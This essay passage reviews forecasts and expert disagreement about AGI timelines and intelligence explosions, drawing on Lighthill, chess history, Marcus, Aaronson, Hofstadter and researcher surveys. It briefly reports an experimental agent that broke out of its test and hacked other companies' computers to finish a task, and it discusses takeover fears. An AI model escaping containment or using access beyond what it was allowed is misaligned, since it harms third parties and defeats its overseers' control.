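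### A forecast that helped to come true

Lighthill also predicted that over the next 25 years automation and brain modelling would move closer to engineering and biology, category B would lose prestige and then money, and AI would break up as a single subject.

Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after Lighthill's report, according to Bushell (2025) in *Brain boxes*. The overview in Lighthill and colleagues describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, until a meeting in September 1982 led to a new national programme. In 1986 Lighthill told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". His forecast deserves little credit, because his own report helped bring about the outcome.

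The report was also less independent than it looked. Agar shows that the Council gave Lighthill initial guidance, and that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Category B was the part of AI furthest from practical problems, so an outsider with that belief was likely to judge it harshly. McCarthy complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many people he had consulted but cited no specific papers.

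Some insiders agreed with Lighthill, however. Christopher Longuet-Higgins was a theoretical chemist who had moved to Edinburgh, one of Britain's two main centres for AI, to study how the brain stores information. He saw little point in AI except as a tool for understanding the mind. Bushell notes that Longuet-Higgins coined the term "cognitive science" in his reply to Lighthill. The discipline has since produced many of AI's critics.

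### Chess

Chess forecasts are unusually easy to score because a match has a date and a winner. In 1968 John McCarthy and Donald Michie, two leading AI researchers, predicted that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* recounts that David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet them and others £1,250 that they were wrong. The bet's terms were easier to meet than the prediction, because the computer only had to beat Levy.

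Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7. He had once said that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, but according to Standpoint the program's strength surprised him, and he then said that "nothing would surprise me". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on 11 May 1997 (Plotnitsky, *Penrose's Triangles*). McCarthy and Michie were right about what would happen, but it took 29 years instead of ten.

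Lighthill had used chess to decide between the sceptics and the enthusiasts. In 1972 the best programs played like an experienced club amateur, and masters beat them easily. He found this discouraging after 25 years of work on computer chess. He explained that people supplied the intelligence, through a hand-made formula for judging positions, while the computer supplied only speed and reliability. That is also a fair description of Deep Blue, which beat the world champion less than 25 years after he wrote. He had understood the method but underestimated what it could achieve. He also reported that nobody considered learning programs suitable for chess. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and beat the best conventional program.

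Roger Penrose used chess to illustrate his claim that computers lack understanding. Plus Magazine's review of *Shadows of the Mind* describes his example of a computer that fails to see that a wall of pawns makes a game a draw. The computer looks ahead move by move and has no concept of a barrier.

In 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published a similar puzzle, designed to defeat a computer but not a person. White has only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and a pawn. But Black can move only its bishops, and they can't attack a king on a white square. White can therefore draw under the fifty-move rule by moving the king around on white squares, as long as White doesn't capture a rook or advance one particular pawn.

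ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reports testing the position on two programs. One put Black ahead by the equivalent of about 32 pawns and the other by about 25, so the Institute was right that computers misjudged it. But Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, expected programs playing White to draw easily, because they would also just move the king. He said some very old ones might take a rook and lose.

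Friedel also removed two of the bishops, and an old program then found the draw within seconds. This suggests that the extra bishops made the search fail by multiplying the possible moves, which is Lighthill's combinatorial explosion again. That is a weakness of one method of computing. Solving the puzzle does not require an insight that no computer could have, and a programmer could add a test for blocked positions.

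In an interview with Patel (1995), in *The ascendancy of man*, Penrose made the broader claim that it was "simply wrong" to think neural networks, if trained for long enough, would develop qualities that look like human understanding. Taken literally, this claim has failed, because people now mistake the output of neural networks for human work every day. If Penrose meant real understanding, the claim rests on his Gödel argument, and nothing a machine does could refute it. He also told Patel that a non-human and perhaps non-biological device might one day be genuinely intelligent, though not by computing.

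### Forecasts of early AGI

Believers in AGI have a worse record than sceptics at predicting when it will arrive. Sabine Hossenfelder lists three of their forecasts in her essay for Nautilus. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky thought human-level machine intelligence was a few years away. In 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted a technological singularity within 30 years.

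Simon's and Minsky's forecasts were wrong by decades, as was I. J. Good's view that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge was wrong to predict a singularity within thirty years, by 2023. But his essay also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has four years left.

The best-known recent forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year. By November 2025 Kokotajlo was giving a date of around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. He and his colleagues Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead have continued to revise their dates, and Wiblin lists an update from the first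 quarter of 2026. Revising a forecast is sensible, but judging its accuracy also requires the original date, because a forecast whose date keeps moving can never be shown to be wrong.

Hossenfelder concludes that people at the frontier of research "vastly overestimate the pace at which the world can be changed". Her examples support part of this, because they show that famous researchers expected AGI far too early. That is a good reason to distrust enthusiasts' confident predictions of when it will arrive.

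Earlier predictions provide much less evidence about an intelligence explosion. Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980, but his error doesn't show what happens after machines can do all human work, because that situation has never arisen. Good was also wrong about when an ultraintelligent machine would be built, but his claim that it would then design better machines remains untested. The first tests will come from forecasts like *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's, which put dates on both AGI and the takeoff after it. METR's estimate that AI has helped to speed up Anthropic's progress 1.9-fold is relevant, but it describes the period before AGI.

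### What the famous failures hide

Until AGI arrives, the only forecasts of its date that can be proved wrong are those that were too early. Suppose that in 1970 a hundred people each picked a different year from 1980 to 2079, and that AGI will arrive in 2035. By the end of 2026, 47 of them have been proved wrong, all for being too optimistic. Another 44 picked a year after 2035 and will turn out to have been too pessimistic, but nobody can know that yet. The failures so far rule out the early dates but do not show that the next date is also too early.

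Writers also tend to repeat the boldest statements of the most famous people. Hossenfelder lists Simon and Minsky because they were eminent and badly wrong, and a cautious forecast by an unknown researcher is less memorable. But Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that most people who had studied general problem-solving programs thought, correctly, that it was unrealistic to expect systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before 2000.

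Sceptics benefit from a different kind of selection. Claims such as "not in the foreseeable future" and "nowhere near" have no deadlines, so they rarely appear on lists of failed predictions.

### Scientists' answers in 2008 and 2015

Two collections reduce this problem because their editors chose the contributors before anyone knew who would be right. In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* devoted a special issue to the singularity. In his introduction, Glenn Zorpette mentioned the singularity's nickname, "the rapture of the geeks", and gave the time between generations of self-improving machines as weeks or days.

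Most of the prominent sceptics in the issue gave no date. Steven Pinker wrote that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", and that being able to imagine a future does not make it likely. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), called the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple—and wrong". He was criticising the habit of taking exponential growth to its logical conclusion. Neither man named anything that AI would be unable to do by 2026, so its progress since 2008 doesn't refute them.

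The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought a singularity might happen some day, but doubted that it would in the next couple of centuries, because he believed life and intelligence were far more complex than its believers supposed. Most of that period is still to come, but he has since abandoned the forecast.

In 2015 the website *Edge* asked nearly 200 scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. The physicists disagreed with one another. Freeman Dyson answered that such machines did not exist and were unlikely to in the foreseeable future, but added that he was often wrong. Sean Carroll argued that people are themselves machines that think. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, expected machines to surpass biological intelligence in the long run. Pinker wrote mostly about the machines' motives rather than timing, and attacked the fear that they would want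 to take over.

Of these, Dyson's answer is the closest to a forecast about capability, and whether it was right depends on what he would have counted as thinking. Eleven years later, machines prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. Dyson's answer was a poor guide to what AI would soon be able to do. Carroll's and Rees's answers concerned what is possible in principle, so no deadline applies to them.

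### Marcus's predictions for 2025 and 2026

Gary Marcus makes his predictions a year at a time, so he risks being proved wrong far more than most sceptics do. At the end of 2025, he scored his own "high confidence" predictions for the year and judged that 16 of the 17 had come true. Several of the outcomes he mentioned, such as "the economics look dubious", are matters of opinion, but others can be compared with Wiblin's account of the same period.

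Marcus correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, contrary to Elon Musk, whom he names. Marcus also called OpenAI's GPT-5 underwhelming. Wiblin agrees that the public saw it as a massive flop, but says it was exactly on the existing trend in capabilities.

Marcus concluded that AI agents had not proved reliable. This was true for most of the year but soon went out of date. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and during December tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave it to do substantial projects alone. Karpathy reversed his view within two months.

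Marcus's claim about scaling, the practice of improving models with more data and computing power, has held up worst. He wrote that many people would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, progress was two to three times faster after September 2024 than before. Wiblin says he knows of no progress by then on the missing ingredients critics had named, such as learning on the job. He also says he knows of no better explanation for the new agents than more scaling and more training by trial and error.

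Marcus's predictions for 2026 can nearly all be given at least a provisional score:

| Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Right so far |
| Humanoid robots for the home will be mostly demonstrations | Open until makers report how many are working in homes |
| More work on world models and on hybrids of neural networks and older methods | Probably right, but he set no threshold |
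| 2025 will prove to be the peak of the AI bubble | Looks wrong |
| The backlash against AI will grow and reach the midterm elections | Right about the backlash |
| His 2026 predictions will be less accurate than those for 2025 | Probably right |

Marcus's clearest miss is his prediction about the bubble. In the first half of 2026 the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700 per cent. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38 per cent to over 70 per cent in the year to May, so it was not simply selling at a loss. Renting an H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50 per cent more in July than in December, although better chips were available. Marcus allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, and a crash could still come. But even if it did, investors would have lost their nerve after 2025, and the peak would have been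 later than he said.

In the last row, Marcus expected his predictions to be less accurate in 2026 because researchers were becoming more open to ideas other than language models. They probably have been less accurate, but mainly because language models improved so much.

His doubts about reliability are still partly justified. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb at METR that when a model completes a set of tasks half the time on average, it always succeeds at about a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so a company that needed all the work done would have to keep some staff.

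### Hofstadter and Aaronson change their minds

Hofstadter's change of mind is striking because he had spent his career arguing that intelligence is deep and hard to imitate. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue showed that he was wrong, since it could only play chess. Sceptics can count this in their favour, because a feat that had seemed to require general intelligence turned out not to. But it also showed that Hofstadter could misjudge what was difficult for a machine.

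In a 2023 podcast interview, Douglas Hofstadter said that the progress of AI had undermined some of his core beliefs and that he found it terrifying. He had long expected machines to take centuries to leave humanity far behind, but now thought they might do so soon. He was particularly puzzled that something resembling deep thought could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction, because his own theory of the mind is built on loops. In an essay for *The Atlantic* that July, however, he complained that GPT-4's attempt to write in his voice was nothing like him.

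Scott Aaronson changed his mind more gradually. In *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), he reviewed Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045 and wrote that, if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for unforeseeable surprises.

His main reason came from his own field, theoretical computer science. He compared building human-level AI to settling whether P equals NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In both cases, he wrote, nobody could yet answer vastly easier questions, so it made no sense to estimate how far away either goal was. He had also worked on AI, including a team of football-playing robots, and had learned a lot about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence.

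Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance with knowledge. He argued that people who don't know how to build something will feel that it is very far off, whether or not it is, and that powered flight had looked fifty years away or impossible even when it was five years away. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of essentially no goal that people had reached through millennia of hard work.

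Yudkowsky was right that if there were easier questions nobody could answer, Aaronson had grounds for refusing to give a date, but not for guessing centuries. However, the example of flight is selective, because it leaves out the inventions that looked fifty years away and still do. Not knowing when AGI will arrive is no better a reason to expect it soon than to expect it in centuries.

Aaronson's idea of a superintelligence stayed much the same between 2008 and 2022. In 2008 he doubted that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs, because any universal computer can simulate any other, only slower or faster. He added that a human who thought ten thousand times faster would be "a pretty impressive fellow". In 2022 he described a similar superintelligence to Pinker, a sped-up Einstein. He had, however, changed his view of how soon such an AI would arrive, and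 that year he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

In 2008 Aaronson used the question of whether P equals NP to explain why nobody could say how distant human-level AI was. By November 2026 AI was producing results in his own subject faster than he could absorb them. On 25 November he wrote on his blog that, for the first time, he felt in his bones that a proof that P ≠ NP was not far off.

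## How the groups compare and why they disagree

Scott Aaronson and Douglas Hofstadter changed their minds about how far away AGI is. Most of the other scientists in the dispute have not, but they don't all doubt the same claim. A dash in the table means a person's main arguments leave the claim open.

| Scientist | AGI is possible | AGI is near | AGI will set off an explosion | It will quickly transform science and the economy | Main reason |
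|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Penrose | Rejects, for computers | Rejects | Rejects | – | Understanding is not computation |
| David Deutsch | Accepts | Doubts | Doubts | – | Nobody knows how people create explanations |
| Steven Pinker | Doubts the concept | Rejects | Rejects | Doubts | Intelligence is many abilities, and experiments take time |
| Sean Carroll | Accepts | Rejected in 2023 | – | – | Language models lack world models and motives |
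| Gary Marcus | Accepts | Rejects for 2026 and 2027 | – | – | Neural networks fail on unfamiliar problems |
| Theodore Modis | – | – | Rejects | Rejects | Growth follows S-curves |
| Sabine Hossenfelder | Accepts | Accepts | Rejected in 2024 | Doubts the speed | Energy and missing data |
| Douglas Natelson | – | Doubts | – | Doubts | Power plants and factories take years |
| Matthew Schwartz | Accepts | Accepts | – | Expects it in physics | Models improve much faster than people |
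| Douglas Hofstadter | Accepts | Thinks it may be | – | – | AI did what he had expected to take centuries |
| Stephen Hawking | Accepted | – | Thought it likely | Feared it | Machines could redesign themselves faster than people evolve |
| Max Tegmark | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Each model would build a better one |
| Anthony Aguirre | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Companies are combining autonomy, generality and intelligence |

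Only Penrose thinks a computer could never achieve AGI. The other sceptics disagree with each other almost as much as with the believers. Hossenfelder expected AI to outsmart people soon, the sort of view Carroll had called extremely wrong a year earlier. The sceptics therefore can't be counted together as opponents of a single claim. Pinker, Hossenfelder, Modis and Deutsch all lean against the idea that an intelligence explosion would follow AGI, but each for a different reason, and any of these reasons could be wrong without affecting the others.

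### Hawking, Tegmark and Aguirre

In a 2014 newspaper article, the cosmologist Stephen Hawking, Tegmark, the physicist Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell argued that no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than they do in a human brain. In a BBC interview that December, Hawking added that a machine with full human intelligence could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up.

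Hawking's first point is about physics, and Deutsch would agree with it. His second is I. J. Good's argument and has the same gap. Evolution is slow, with about 25 years to a human generation, but that does not show that each redesign would make the next one just as easy. Hawking's standing as a physicist gives him no special authority on that question.

Stephen Hawking had a good answer to Pinker, who thinks people wrongly assume that clever machines would want to take over. Hawking said in 2015 that the danger was competence, not malice, giving the example of someone building a hydroelectric dam who floods an ants' nest without hating the ants.

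Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, defines AGI as AI that can do everything as well as a well-educated person. In July 2026 he said in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that it did not exist yet. A paper he had co-written put GPT-4 at 27 per cent of the way there and GPT-5 at 57 per cent. Those models came out 29 months apart, so at the same rate the score would reach 100 per cent in early 2029. But the score averages different abilities, and the ones AI still lacks may well be the hardest to achieve.

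Tegmark expects that once AI is better at making AI than anyone at the companies, each version will create the next "at a crazy rapid pace". He gives no argument for that pace. He compares the outcome to a zoo, where the cleverer species is never the one in the cages. His fear of losing control doesn't depend on a rapid pace, because people could also lose control of machines that took thirty years to overtake them.

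Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others to reduce the risks of powerful technology. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with one or two of these properties can be a useful tool, but one with all three could replace people. Companies could also run huge numbers of copies of it to do AI research, so he expects superintelligence to follow soon after. He wants governments to limit the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI.

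Autonomy was what earlier language models most obviously lacked. According to Democracy Now!, an experimental OpenAI agent spent four and a half days on a task in July, broke out of its test and hacked into several other companies' computers to finish the task. This is good evidence that autonomy is growing, which is one part of Aguirre's argument, but it provides little evidence about how soon superintelligence would follow.

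A physicist can also worry about AI without expecting an intelligence explosion. Michael Nielsen, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), argues that a deeper understanding of the world always brings more power to damage it as well as to improve it. This already applies to genetic engineering and would also apply to superintelligence.

### What surveys of AI researchers found

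AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the next round, from December 2024, which AI Impacts published only this September.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, included a survey in its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks new questions each month of computer scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate prediction on many subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the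 panel's spring round. The news site Cybernews ran the most recent and smallest poll, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* summarises.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,714 of the 2,778 | When could machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 774 of the 2,778 | When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2116 |
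| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 in total | The same two questions | 2042 for tasks, 2098 for occupations |
| AAAI, March 2025 | 475, mostly academics | Will scaling up current approaches yield AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Experts and superforecasters | If most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, in what year will that happen? | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
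| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | When will AI do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person? | 22% said it already does; another 44% said within five years |

The first two rows are the strangest. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that before respondents were asked about all occupations, they had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may make full automation seem harder than thinking about "every task" does.

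The  way researchers were asked for a probability also affected their forecasts. Some gave the year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the chance by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers implied a 50 per cent chance in 34 years. A single year quoted from such a survey therefore reflects the wording of the question as much as the researchers' views.

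*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises another doubt, which is whether forecasters habitually put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2026 study leaves the question open. The 2023 date was 24 years away, the 2024 date was 18 years away, and LEAP's experts again gave a date 24 years away. However, in 2016 researchers gave 2061, 45 years away, so they have not always chosen dates in that range. Their forecasts may have moved into it because AI improved.

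### What AI researchers expect after AGI

Grace and colleagues also asked about an intelligence explosion. They described the argument that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years, and the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly right. But the median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them, and a 60 per cent chance that it would be within 30 years.

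In 2023 the typical AI researcher did not expect a rapid takeoff, defined as one within two years, but did think superintelligence would probably come within a generation of human-level AI. On rapid takeoff, the sceptical physicists were in line with the field and closer to its middle than Tegmark is.

A later pilot study, cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), asked whether AI progress could triple in speed in the next few years, so that two years brought as much progress as six did at the pace of 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a 20 per cent chance and superforecasters gave it 8 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 per cent if AI had become better than human researchers at month-long projects. METR has since estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which is a good part of the way to threefold, though the estimate covers only one company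 and is based on benchmarks.

### Why the newest polls seem to conflict

Sceptics often cite the AAAI figure of 76 per cent. It shows that most respondents expected AGI to need more than larger versions of existing systems, but not that they expected it to take a long time. In the Cybernews poll, 52 per cent said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 66 per cent said it existed already or would within five years. At least 18 per cent therefore gave both answers, and apparently expected the breakthrough soon.

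LEAP's median of 2050 looks much more cautious. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. This is strict, but it should be easier to meet than AI Impacts' "every task" because it leaves out physical work. Yet LEAP's experts gave a later date. The two surveys asked different people, and LEAP also counted AGI as achieved only if most of its panel agreed that it existed.

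The 2050 figure also assumes that the panel will agree on AGI before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying that by the 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 under this assumption suggests only a 40 per cent chance by 2050, with AGI becoming more likely than not in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines two medians, but newspapers that print "experts expect AGI in 2050" still overstate what the panel said.

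The panel has been too cautious about short-term progress. In the same round, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours. The panellists do revise their forecasts. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share whose most likely outcome for 2040 was a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38 to 53 per cent.

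The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) wrongly stated that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. The question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. Someone could be sure that progress would be moderate and still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out the error.

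None of these surveys polled physicists or cognitive scientists as a group. The Institute of Physics asked its respondents about AI as a research tool. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) did the same and found that 98 per cent of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Those scientists came from seven fields, including physics, but all of them had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics, and OpenAI employs or pays the paper's three researchers. A physicist could also expect AI to speed up discovery and still think AGI is a century away. Claims about what "physicists think" of AGI dates or a takeoff therefore rest on the views of individuals like those in the table.

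### Facts, forecasts and definitions

People with the same facts can still reach opposite conclusions, and this seems to be the usual pattern. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break eight years of Lex Fridman podcast interviews into separate premises, then compared 9,182 pairs of arguments, one optimistic and one pessimistic, about whether AI threatens human existence.

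In the pairs that conflicted, 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26 per cent about what will happen, 19 per cent about present facts, 11 per cent about values and roughly 4 per cent about definitions. Present facts made up a larger share of the premises in those pairs, about 39 per cent.

The disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy shows how much can depend on takeoff speed. They agree about what AI can do now, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. But they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of their other disagreements follow from that one. They also disagree about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

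Podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be the ones that persuaded them. But Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project brought opposing experts together for months and reached a similar conclusion about why they disagree, and that the experts' views moved only a little closer. Giving sceptics and believers more facts about current models may therefore change fewer minds than hoped.

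Definitions probably matter more for AGI dates than that 4 per cent suggests. In the Cybernews poll, 22 per cent thought AGI had already arrived, while Tegmark, who expects it soon, says it has not. They are very likely looking at the same models. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that the usual definitions select abilities that companies can measure and sell and leave out others, such as empathy. It calls AGI scientifically meaningless as a description of human intelligence. That complaint about the word is fair, but it doesn't affect forecasts such as LEAP's, which specify the jobs, the standard and the cost.

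### Trends without mechanisms

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the disagreement to different views of history. In their account, "transformationalists" and sceptics differ over whether intelligence needs biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what shape technological change takes. Knowing more about how neural networks work does not settle any of these questions.

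Their earliest example of extrapolation is the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and generalised this into a law of acceleration for all technology. He later extended the law to thought itself and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Vernor Vinge went further in 1983, writing that nobody could yet predict which technical process would lead to a singularity, but that this did not matter because the trend was enough.

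Deutsch holds almost the reverse view, that a trend is no guide to what comes next unless we can explain it. This difference in habit recurs throughout the dispute. Natelson and Hossenfelder ask what would have to be built, while forecasters plot the length of tasks that AI can do and extend the line.

Trend extrapolation has done better over the last few years, as the arrival of working agents showed, but it has done badly over decades, as Adams's forecast and the population fit that reached infinity in November 2026 both show. A reasonable rule is to trust a steady trend for another doubling or two and to ask for a mechanism beyond that. Aschenbrenner's power forecast, for example, was good for 2026 but looks too high for 2028. An intelligence explosion lies well outside the range of any trend so far, so people who forecast one need a mechanism.

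### Money, careers and contact with the models

Each side also attributes the other's views to self-interest. AI companies attract investors by promising AGI. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some people who warn about AI of wanting regulations that would protect their own firms from competition. Marcus has founded an AI company and built a second career criticising language models, and Tegmark and Aguirre lead an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. People on every side have such interests, which are a reason to check their evidence but can't show who is right.

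Comparing researchers at universities with those at the leading AI companies comes close to separating the influence of interests from that of evidence. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

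There are at least three possible reasons for that gap:

- Company researchers own shares and have staked their careers on AI.
- People who already expected AGI were more likely to join.
- Company researchers use stronger models, months before anyone else.

Twenty-five interviews aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, though one person's career can at least rule out the second. David Robinson was sceptical of both triumphant and apocalyptic views of AI when he joined OpenAI in 2023 to lead the team that documents its models' abilities and risks. Three years later he resigned, no longer able to dismiss the arguments for catastrophic risk. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* finds him credible, but questions whether anyone can work somewhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions.

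Better evidence comes from people who changed their minds without joining an AI company, such as Hofstadter and Suvrat Raju, who tested models on unpublished physics problems. Their new views can't be explained by absorbing an employer's assumptions. Contact with good models does seem to shift opinion on what AI can do. People learn less from it about an intelligence explosion, which nobody inside or outside the companies has seen.

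### Whether to defer to AI insiders

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent, which Geoffrey Hinton called "not unreasonable". Prospect criticises journalists for assuming that the makers of the technology must know best. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who argues that news outlets believe industry insiders uncritically, whether they are enthusiastic or terrified, and put everyone else in a "sceptics box".

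Insiders have one strong claim to be heard, because most of the evidence on self-improvement is inside their companies. Only Anthropic's staff, for example, know what its unreleased models contribute to its research.

People who take superintelligence seriously can also point to their record. Williams recalls a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. He wrote it before he joined OpenAI, so its success is evidence for a way of thinking about AI, not for the value of working at an AI company.

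There are good reasons not to defer completely to the people who build AI systems. Building a system is a different skill from forecasting its effects, as Grace and colleagues say of their own respondents. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, adding that he is "mildly depressed".

Insiders also hear a lot from one another. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes an annual gathering in Berkeley of a few hundred AI researchers, executives, activists and others. The researchers' median age was probably around 30, and the mood was friendly with an undercurrent of dread. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, remarked there that "long timelines aren't what they used to be". Twenty people at such an event who expect superintelligence by 2030 provide much less evidence than twenty independent forecasts would.

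The Forecasting Research Institute reports no systematic differences between the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), so choosing a different profession to trust doesn't help much. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts. Two economists chosen at random may differ more than the average economist does from the average computer scientist. The panel as a whole expected much slower progress than the heads of the AI companies do.

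It makes more sense to choose different experts for different claims. Physicists know how much energy a computation needs, and clinical researchers know how long a drug trial takes. Physicists who test AI on their own calculations are better judges of whether it can do them than OpenAI or Bender. METR has the best arrangement so far for judging whether AI is speeding up AI research, because it lets outsiders examine a company's internal records. No existing profession is expert in what happens after AGI.

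Williams made a related point in his interview with Mounk, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*. He thinks AI touches too many subjects to suit narrow specialists, and that the resulting uncertainty is one reason people disagree so spectacularly even about basic things.

### Williams on responsible scepticism

In his November essay, Williams says a responsible sceptic accepts that AI has improved very fast, doesn't call it fancy autocomplete or predict that it is about to hit a wall, and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. He thinks such a sceptic can still reasonably doubt that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years. Penrose doesn't fit this description, and neither does some of what Marcus has said about scaling, but Hossenfelder would.

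His first reason for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare, and believers are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in history, so they need extraordinary evidence.

This is right as a starting point, but evidence can greatly change a sceptic's estimate. Someone who gives a claim a 1 per cent chance, then sees evidence 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, should raise that estimate to about 17 per cent. The superforecasters who gave the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3 per cent chance were presumably applying the same principle, but didn't raise their estimate enough. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however, is strong evidence about mathematics but much weaker evidence that factories and hospitals will change within a few years.

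Williams knows of no conclusive argument against the believers and concludes that sceptics must allow that they may be right. This counts against the computer scientist Cal Newport, who states flatly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Newport may be right, but certainty needs an argument as strong as a proof, and the closest thing to a proof, by van Rooij and colleagues, doesn't work.

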